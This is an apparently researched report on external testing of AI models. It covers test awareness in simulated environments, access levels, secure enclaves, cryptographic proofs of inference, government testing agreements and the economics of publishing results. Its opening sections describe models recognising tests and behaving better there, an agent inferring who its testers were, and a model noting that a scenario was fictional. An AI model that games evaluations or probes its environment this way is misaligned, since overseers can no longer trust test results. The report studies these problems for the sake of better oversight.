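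A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognises half of all tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate would be 5%. Testers could drop every run in which the model appeared to recognise the test, which would bring the measured rate back to 10% if the remaining runs were typical. But the model may recognise a test without showing it, or the only tests it fails to recognise may be the most ordinary tasks, which give it little opportunity to misbehave.

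Simulated environments contain more clues about who is running them than testers expect. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knows it is inside a testing institute has good reason to suspect it is being tested, though the experiment does not show that OpenClaw behaved differently because of what it learned.

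Conversely, a model that assumes it is in a simulation may do things in a real system that it would otherwise avoid, so teaching models to expect tests could itself be dangerous.

One response is to use records of real conversations. A tester takes a conversation between a user and an older model, cuts it off at some point, and has the new model write the next reply. The user's words are real, so they contain fewer signs of a test, and the tester doesn't have to build a mock company. Romero and colleagues report that OpenAI found that this method could often replace a simulated environment. Even WildChat, a noisy collection of chatbot conversations, was a useful and cheaper complement to a full simulation.

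Testers who replay old conversations with a new model learn most about single replies, because nobody knows what the user would have said next if the reply had been different. With agents, someone still has to simulate the results of the new model's actions. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only after they discover what the new model can do. Even so, shared records could let outsiders make the same comparison as a developer, provided that users' privacy is protected.

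A successful environment eventually becomes too easy. By December 2026, success rates in Zero Energy no longer distinguished GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, because both succeeded in every completed run. Time and cost still distinguished them, since both measures had fallen by more than half. Testers can therefore still get some use from an environment that the best models always solve.

Harder environments may still produce a useful spread of scores. Irregular's set of simulated attacks, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to plan, adapt and recover from its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on it was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI could also make Zero Energy harder and more realistic by adding defenders.

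### Simulating policy

Simulation can also represent the governments and companies that make decisions about AI. People play these roles in tabletop exercises, while agent-based models use simulated actors that follow rules and respond to one another. Han and colleagues' model of a race between two firms and Gan's model of a pause between two countries are small examples of the second kind. A user could compare policies by changing the penalties or the cost of monitoring.

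Such comparisons would be fairer if the simulations shared assumptions. In Han and colleagues' model, firms do better by cutting corners even when it makes them 2% faster and carries a 10% risk of disaster, because the faster firm takes the whole prize. If the firms divided the prize in proportion to their speed, a firm facing a safe competitor would get about 48 from cutting corners and 51 from staying safe. Two governments using different versions of the model could disagree about whether firms need penalties without noticing that their disagreement is about how the market works.

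*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) proposes testing AI rules in simulations before governments adopt them. Companies adapt to rules, for example by splitting a product into parts that each fall below a legal threshold. A simulation could reveal such responses early. Paz values simulations for "revealing unintended consequences" rather than for prediction.

That modest aim is sensible because the predictions would be difficult to check. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) draws on simulations of why engineering students drop out. In those simulations, a teachers' strike delayed lessons, and where students had to pass courses in a strict order, the delay could push some of them out permanently. Universities have records of many students over many semesters, so researchers can compare a simulation with what happened. AI policy researchers have only a few leading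 companies and a few years of voluntary agreements to study, and Paz accepts that comparable data are largely missing.

With so few cases, different explanations can fit the same history. Suppose companies in one model accept government testing because they fear regulation, and companies in another accept it because they want free expert help. Both models would reproduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's decision to sign the 2024 US agreements. But if a government promised never to regulate, the companies would leave in the first model and stay in the second.

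Language models have made policy simulations easier to build, since they can play a minister or a chief executive without anyone writing rules for the role. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that this makes the results look more reliable than they are. A model may write a speech that sounds like a minister's without making the decision a minister would make. Small changes to a role's description or to what each actor remembers can also change the outcome.

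Li and Tao want modellers to state what each actor can see and the order in which the actors move. The order matters in the race model at a disaster risk of 0.7, where uncertainty about a competitor can lead both firms to cut corners. If one firm visibly commits to safety before the other chooses, both will stay safe. A modeller who chose the order for convenience might wrongly attribute the result to the policy under study.

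No common standard exists for checking these simulations either. Li and Tao describe the evaluation of such simulations as fragmented, with many studies presenting a few convincing transcripts and little information on how much results vary between runs. A shared standard could at least require modellers to publish their assumptions, run each simulation many times and report all outcomes. Modellers could also try to reproduce the history of older voluntary programmes, such as the environmental standard ISO 14001. Success would give some support to a simulation's account of why companies join, although a factory's pollution is much easier to measure than an AI model's dangers.

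## Testing a model without opening it

An outside evaluator can test a model in a simulated network or with a set of questions without access to the model's weights. How much the results prove depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see and change.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call access "black-box" when testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. Grey-box and white-box access expose some or all of its internal workings. The main arrangements, from least to most access, are:

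| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays hidden | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product treats ordinary customers | What the model could do without its safeguards | Bad publicity |
| Interface with safeguards reduced | Roughly how much harm the model could help with | Abilities that no prompt brought out | Misuse or leaks of dangerous answers |
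| Internal signals and training records | More exact scores, and whether the model had seen similar problems before | The weights, and anything missing from the records | Clues that help competitors copy the model or attackers get round its safeguards |
| Weights on a secured machine | How the model behaves after further training or changes to its internal workings | Anything the machine does not let out | Theft of the model if the machine's security fails |

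It is hard to judge how dangerous a model is through its public interface, because a refusal can look like an inability. If a model answers 10% of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, it might answer 12% or 80% with its safeguards off, and those two results would require very different precautions. Testers can also check whether the model is refusing or unable by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

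Internal signals make scores more exact. Before a model chooses a token, it assigns each candidate a probability. If it has a 70% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a tester who sees the probabilities can read off the 70% after one query, while one who sees only answers could ask 100 times and still be wrong by 9 points either way. Reading the probabilities works less well when a model reasons at length first, because each line of reasoning may lead to different probabilities. Outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

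Further training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. This matters even for a model whose weights are secret, since someone who stole them could train the model in the same way.

Training records help testers interpret what they see. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a unicorn that GPT-4 drew in TikZ, a language for making pictures with code. The drawing looks less impressive to anyone who knows that a collection of TikZ animals exists online, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. Developers can offer much less than full records. For instance, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

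Testers need enough time to make use of their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI later had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. With so little time, testers can mostly just run tests they already have. Over a longer period, however, the developer may change the model so much before release that the results no longer apply.

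Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough to test a minor update, while testing a model far more capable than earlier ones may require white-box access. That is reasonable, but a developer has to choose the level of access before outside evaluators run the tests that might show how capable the model is.

### The mutual privacy problem

Testers also have reasons to keep their questions secret. A developer that sees the questions may train its next model on them, even by accident, and questions about weapons or hacking can be dangerous in themselves.

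Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Likewise, $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and $R_M$ is what the owner requires from the evaluator. The symbol $\cap$ picks out the items that two sets share, and $\emptyset$ is a set with nothing in it. There is a mutual privacy problem when

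$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that each side requires something the other wants to hide.

Take a test of biological knowledge:

- $P_M$ = {weights, training data}
- $R_E$ = {training data, model version}
- $P_E$ = {questions, scoring rules}
- $R_M$ = {questions, evidence that the evaluator's computers are secure}

The evaluator wants to see the training data to check whether it contains the test questions, and the model's owner wants to see the questions to check that nobody is misusing a model without safeguards.

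The evaluator needs to know only whether its questions appear in the training data, and the owner needs to know only that the questions stay within agreed limits. But if the evaluator sends its questions to the owner for a search, it reveals the questions it wants to keep secret. A third party that both sides trust, or a machine that neither side can look into, could check the questions against the training data instead.

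Testing through a developer's API protects the developer's model but reveals every test question to the developer. Some developers offer to keep no records, but evaluators have no good way to check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private ones. Evaluators can't easily insist on better terms while testing is voluntary, because a developer can refuse to take part.

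Knowing the test method also makes cheating easier. Volkswagen's cars detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and their emission controls worked properly only during those tests. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it could substitute a better-behaved model without needing to detect the test.

Evaluators may still benefit from telling the developer their methods. After ARC, the group that became METR, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the testers find more if they had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model would bring many of the same benefits and leave the evaluator more independent.

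### A secret test on a secret model

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to build a prototype for testing AI models. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. The procedure has six steps:

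1. The machine starts up with published software and creates an encryption key. Its chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that gives the hash of the software and the key.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the chip maker's signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed on.
3. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the questions and the scoring program. Only the machine can decrypt them.
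4. The machine calculates the hashes of the model and the test, runs the test, and releases a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a second statement that links those hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another secured machine checks that the model has the same hash and signs a statement to accompany the answer.

Limiting the output to one score protects the developer from a dishonest test, because a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while a leading model's weights take up trillions of bits. But the limit also stops the evaluator from reading transcripts, which is how institutes found many of the faults in their 2025 tests of agents.

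The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second and a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on a standard AI chip. Most of this 48-fold difference in cost came from using ordinary processors, since the secure mode only about doubled the cost.

AI chips now have secure modes. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. An 8% loss of speed would add only about $15 to a test that cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, so running costs are no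 longer a good reason to refuse such a test.

Security is the harder problem. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how someone with physical access to a machine can break the protections its attestations depend on. A developer that houses the machine might therefore forge a result, and an evaluator that houses it might steal the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, which limits their use between the United States and China.

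Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on machines from several makers, which makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of three machines has an independent 5% chance of a hidden weakness. There is about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are weak, which a forger would need to falsify every result, but a 14% chance that at least one is weak, which is enough for a thief.

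### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the evaluator rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The evaluator sends a question, and the developer returns an answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Checking the proof takes much less computing than running the model. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing more about the weights than the answer does.

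Making the proof usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). One system, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes to make the proof for one answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

Proving time is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a better chip. Sable does not hide the model's weights, but another system, FlashProve, hides them at a similar speed, though its figure is for texts of only 1,024 tokens.

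Developers could now prove their answers to a short list of questions with a practical amount of computation. Proving the results of long agent tests would take far more. At *Sable*'s rate, a 100-million-token run, the limit in some of AISI's hacking tests, would keep one chip busy for 18 to 28 days. Leading models are probably much larger than 32 billion parameters, and long texts take more computation per token, so the actual time could be longer.

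Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation because it checks only a sample of the calculation. A neural network works in layers, and each value depends on values in the layer before. The developer commits to all these values. The evaluator picks one at random from the final layer and checks that it follows from the earlier values and the committed weights. It then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check until it reaches the original question.

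This check takes milliseconds, and in experiments it always caught the substitution of a model that behaved very differently. It might miss a model that behaves almost the same, and it reveals some information about the real model. Repeating the check helps catch subtler cheating. If one check caught a forgery only 20% of the time, 20 independent checks would catch it about 99% of the time.

None of these methods hides the questions from a developer that runs the model itself. A cryptographic proof can protect the weights and show which model gave an answer, but an evaluator with secret questions still needs a secured machine or a trusted third party.

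### What an authentic result leaves open

An authentic result can come from a bad test. If AISI had run Zero Energy on a secured machine, the chip would have signed the results despite the misconfigured router. Scher and Thiergart think the science of evaluation is too immature to verify many important properties of AI systems, even if engineers solve the security problems.

The model may also recognise the test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of being tested to showing nearly as much as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. A signed score for that model would not be evidence that it behaves the same way with real users.

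Showing that customers get the tested model requires more evidence. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the secured machines that serve customers provide this evidence, so the developer would have to run its whole service on them. Any change to the weights produces a new hash, so a signed result would not cover later updates, and somebody has to decide which updates need a new test. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and safeguards that surround a model in a product, unless the signed statement includes them too.

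Schnabl and colleagues' procedure can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Their prototype used a compressed version of Llama 3.1, which answered 51% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model under slightly different conditions.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler first step. A developer could give each version of a model an arbitrary identification number, then tell evaluators which version they are testing and customers which one they are using. This would depend on the developer's honesty, but it would prevent accidental mix-ups, and a developer who secretly substituted another version would clearly be lying.

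### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

Government testing in the United States relies more on agreements and goodwill than on secure hardware. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five a month before the executive order of June 2026. The other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, have had agreements since August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

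The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that remain unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from elsewhere in the government may take part.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials could use questions about weapons that they would not send to a company's computers. This would protect the evaluator's secrets, but it may require more trust from the developer if the weights have to enter a government facility. It is unclear from the announcement whether they would.

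The announcement also leaves out the text of the agreements, the names of the models, the results, how long CAISI gets for each test, and whether CAISI can examine internal signals or training records. The figure of 40 includes evaluations after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI saw a model early enough for the developer to change it. Some secrecy is justified, but publishing the number of tests and the type of access for each company would reveal very little sensitive information.

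The Next Web points out that companies can withdraw at any time and that CAISI has no power to block a release. A developer worried about a model could therefore keep it away from CAISI and still release it legally.

### Models that anyone can test

A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer refuse a test and may not know that one is taking place.

CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models this way. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers that CAISI controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute another model. CAISI tested the American models in the same report through cloud APIs, which made its private questions less secure with those models than with the Chinese ones.

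CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. It first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup worked. It also followed Z.ai's advice for running the model. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower.

Outside tests like these can fill gaps that a developer leaves. Z.ai had published no results on hacking, on the model's safeguards, or on whether attackers can hijack it when it works as an agent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but did not refuse any of ten longer tasks that involved helping to develop an attack. Such gaps are common. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only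 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of those 31 had results by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private.

Private questions can also change how capable a model appears. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. Training on public questions could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could the difference in tasks, since PortBench requires a model to rewrite whole programs in another programming language.

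CAISI is an American agency, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are behind. However, it chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Sceptics can repeat the public tests on the same weights, but they can't repeat PortBench, whose questions are kept secret to protect them. This makes CAISI's most striking figure harder to check.

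Testers can choose topics that a developer would rather avoid. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Published weights come without full training records, and a downloaded copy may lack safeguards that the developer adds to its own service. Anyone who downloads a model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 after such training, so its results cover only misuse through prompts and give a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

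These tests also tend to come late. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was already on sale, but its weights were not yet public. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of hacking tests. Kimi K3 completed one of these, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts.

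Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Outsiders who can afford the hardware to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can now test Kimi K3 far more thoroughly, but Moonshot can no longer withdraw it if testers find something worse.

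## Published evaluation results as a signal to outsiders

Most customers, investors and governments never test an AI model themselves. They judge it by what they can observe, such as the test results its developer publishes, and may draw conclusions when the developer publishes nothing.

### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed how suspicious buyers can push sellers to reveal even bad news about their products. Suppose AI models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its model's score and can publish or withhold it, but cannot publish a false one. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer.

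If nobody publishes, customers assume that any given model has the average score of 50. Every developer with a score above 50 therefore gains by publishing. Only scores from 0 to 50 then remain unpublished, so customers assume an unpublished score is 25, and everyone above 25 publishes. The assumed score falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until not publishing looks as bad as a score of 0. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly for AI, governments would only need to make sure that published results were true.

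However, publishing can harm a developer by helping competitors or giving a plaintiff evidence. If that harm is equivalent to losing 10 points for each developer, unravelling stops at a score of 20. Customers assume that a developer that doesn't publish scored 10, the average of the scores from 0 to 20. A developer that scored exactly 20 does equally well either way, because publishing leaves it with 20 minus the 10 points of harm. Developers with lower scores do better by not publishing.

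*Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) finds the same pattern in a model of a company and its investors, where the company discloses only sufficiently good news. In the model, more public information can make the company more likely to disclose. If that carries over to AI, tests by bodies such as CAISI could prompt developers to publish more results of their own.

Publishing may also hurt the developers of the best models most, since a detailed report on a leading model helps competitors most. Suppose publishing destroys 60% of the value of a developer's score. If customers assume that a silent developer would score 0, every developer with a score above 0 still publishes. But if every developer stays silent, customers assume a score of 50. Even a developer with a perfect score of 100 would then get only 40 by publishing, so none does. Full disclosure is fragile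 in this case because all the developers would be better off if customers stopped treating silence as a bad sign.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies costs that vary between firms, proves more generally that full disclosure fails a standard test of whether it would last whenever an outcome in which some firms stay silent is possible. The paper also shows that multiplying the value of a good result and the cost of publishing it by the same factor does not change the share of firms that disclose. So if AI developers' secrets and reputations gain value at the same rate, growth in the AI business will not necessarily make developers more open.

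Silence also looks less damning when some developers have nothing to publish. Suppose half of them have never run the test, and customers know this but cannot tell which half. A developer with a bad score can hide among them. If $t$ is the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, then $t$ must equal the average score of everyone who is silent:

$$t=\frac{0.5\times 50+0.5\times\frac{t}{100}\times\frac{t}{2}}{0.5+0.5\times\frac{t}{100}}$$

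The threshold is about 41, so a developer that scored 5 can withhold its result and be treated as if it had scored 41. If only a tenth of developers had not run the test, the threshold would fall to about 24. A public register of who has run which tests would therefore make bad results harder to hide, even if it contained no scores.

Customers must also draw the right conclusion when a developer doesn't publish its results. If half of them always assume that such a developer is average, while the other half reason correctly, developers with scores below 33 won't publish.

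Real companies do not always behave as the argument predicts. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites research on hygiene ratings in which the highest-rated restaurants did not display their ratings, while those rated a little lower displayed theirs to stand out from worse ones. A developer with an excellent reputation may similarly see little need to publish. Bond and Zeng's own explanation is that a company may stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants. A high score on virology questions, for example, could attract a drug company but alarm a government.

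### What developers publish

The classic argument assumes that results are true and that customers can compare and understand them. Developers usually publish test results in a system card (also called a model card or model report) released with a new model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their leading models.

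The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, and they agreed 89% of the time. They settled the other cases by discussion and then let the companies respond. These responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average, so a company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding.

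The average score in 2025 was about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall from 2024 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, partly because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, tightened others and left only nine unchanged. Also, only seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search for information about the other six. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

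On testing, the companies disclosed the following:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, when it released the model | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlapped with the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, when it released the model | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
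| Which outside parties it had hired to assess risks | 5 |
| Results of tests of how well its safeguards worked | 3 |

Unravelling seems to work much better for capabilities than for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while publishing its risks may invite lawsuits. Risk results therefore cost more to publish and earn less, so more companies withhold them. SemiAnalysis's 2026 count of Chinese models found published safety results for under 4% of them, which suggests that companies still lose little by not publishing.

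Most of IBM's competitors did not follow its example, even though its openness should have made their silence look worse. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM may also have had less to lose. It estimated that one of its Granite 3 models had cost about $10 million to build, so describing that model in detail probably revealed fewer valuable secrets than describing a leading model would have.

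Ten more companies did not take part. Among those that gave reasons, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Each explanation may be true, but a company with something to hide could give the same one. Similarly, a developer that withholds a bad score can look the same to outsiders as one that never ran the test.

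### What a reader needs to interpret a score

A company can earn a point in the index for publishing results that few readers can interpret. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a more detailed reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone to misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

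1. The threat: what danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying, and an example question.
2. The test: how many questions it contains, and who or what marked the answers.
3. The model: the exact version, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get its best performance.
4. The results: averages, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
5. The comparison: how human experts did, or another useful yardstick.
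6. The interpretation: what the developer concluded, what result would have changed its mind, and how long it had to study the results before release.

Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. If a detail would help someone misuse a model, the developer can show it to a third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement instead.

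*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers judged the report separately before all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to object. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM, which gave them an interest in showing that it was useful, but they published the reasons for their judgements.

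These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, and they still left out a lot. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

The companies could have improved by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company. No company met the other seven. For example, none printed a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from its model, or specified what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

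Readers could not easily compare the three companies' results even when all three used versions of the same test, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind reported the uncertainty in its score but no human score for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported a human score but no uncertainty.

OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI was not necessarily trying to mislead anyone. But a reader who did not know that an easier version can hide progress might have wrongly concluded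 from OpenAI's scores that o3 was no more dangerous than o1.

A missing comparison can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. But the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

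All three reports came out before STREAM, and developers may have improved their reporting since. A high STREAM rating also doesn't show that a test was good, because a developer could fully describe a test that was far too easy.

The standard also cannot guarantee honest reporting. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" policy, in which companies publish information to clear standards and others independently check their safety claims. A secured machine that signs test results can help with the checking, but it cannot reveal results that a developer decided not to publish.

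### The first Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has tried to collect comparable information about whole companies rather than single models. Its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an international economic organisation, launched a framework for companies to report on how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reporting cycle, using the companies' reports, interviews and a survey with 110 responses.

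Participants answer 39 questions on subjects such as how they test for risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD published the first 19 reports in May 2025 and had received 24 by late November. Japanese organisations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canada and Germany accounted for two each, and the other four came from South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark. The organisations included telecommunications operators and consultancies as well as AI developers. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

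Answering the reports' questions helped companies settle who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Companies could also hope to win the trust of customers and potential recruits, and to influence future rules. Some small companies listed the many standards they followed to show that they were more mature than their size suggested. The internal benefits do not require anyone else to read the report, which matters because about half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

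Readers gained less because the reports were hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as AI developers and others as AI users. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which the organisations could later change or delete.

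Some of the trouble came from the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. A company could answer that it had a privacy policy and say little about what the policy required. Few organisations gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether their safety measures worked. Most also failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do.

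Bogen and colleagues found that leading developers sometimes provided less detail than others, and relied on documents they had already written for their own purposes, despite having the staff to provide more and facing the most public scrutiny.

This vagueness weakens the reward for good practice, because a company with excellent safeguards gets little credit if its report looks much like everyone else's. Companies with poor safeguards also have reason to oppose a stricter format. Participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

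Bogen and colleagues recommend more structured questions, some quantitative measures and clear labels showing which parts outsiders have audited. They also suggest that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI products, which could lead weaker companies to publish. In the example where publishing costs 10, doubling the reward for a good score without raising the cost would mean that companies stay silent only if they score below 10, rather than below 20. But governments would first need reports that let them judge a company's practices rather than how well it writes about them.

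### When a score becomes a target

Once customers and investors rely on comparable scores, developers have a reason to raise them in ways that do little for users. Suppose a benchmark gives coding 80% of the marks and clear communication 20%, while customers would weight them 30% and 70%. A developer that can improve either ability by 10 points would gain 8 points on the benchmark by improving coding, but only 2 by improving communication. By the customers' weights, improving coding is worth 3 points and improving communication is worth 7.

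A developer can also raise its score through luck, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. If it submits ten equally good versions to a test with a typical random error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, before it released Llama 4. In simulations from the same research, testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points on the site's scale. A score published this way is authentic, but readers will misjudge it unless they know about the other attempts.

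Dave and colleagues argue that problems such as inflated scores arise when companies tailor their work to the tests that measure them. They treat evaluation as shared infrastructure that customers, investors and regulators depend on. As with other shared tests, the evaluator's income rarely reflects the full value of its scores to those who use them. Some evaluators may seek money from the companies they score, for example by selling them extra attempts. Medicine and aviation have faced similar conflicts between private incentives and public safety, and rely on measures such as independent review and compulsory reporting. Dave and colleagues accept that the comparison is imperfect, since AI changes quickly and people disagree more about what its tests should measure.

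### A simulated market for evaluations

In October 2026, Dave and colleagues described a simulation they built to study how a change in testing affects everyone who uses the results. It contains six AI companies, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month.

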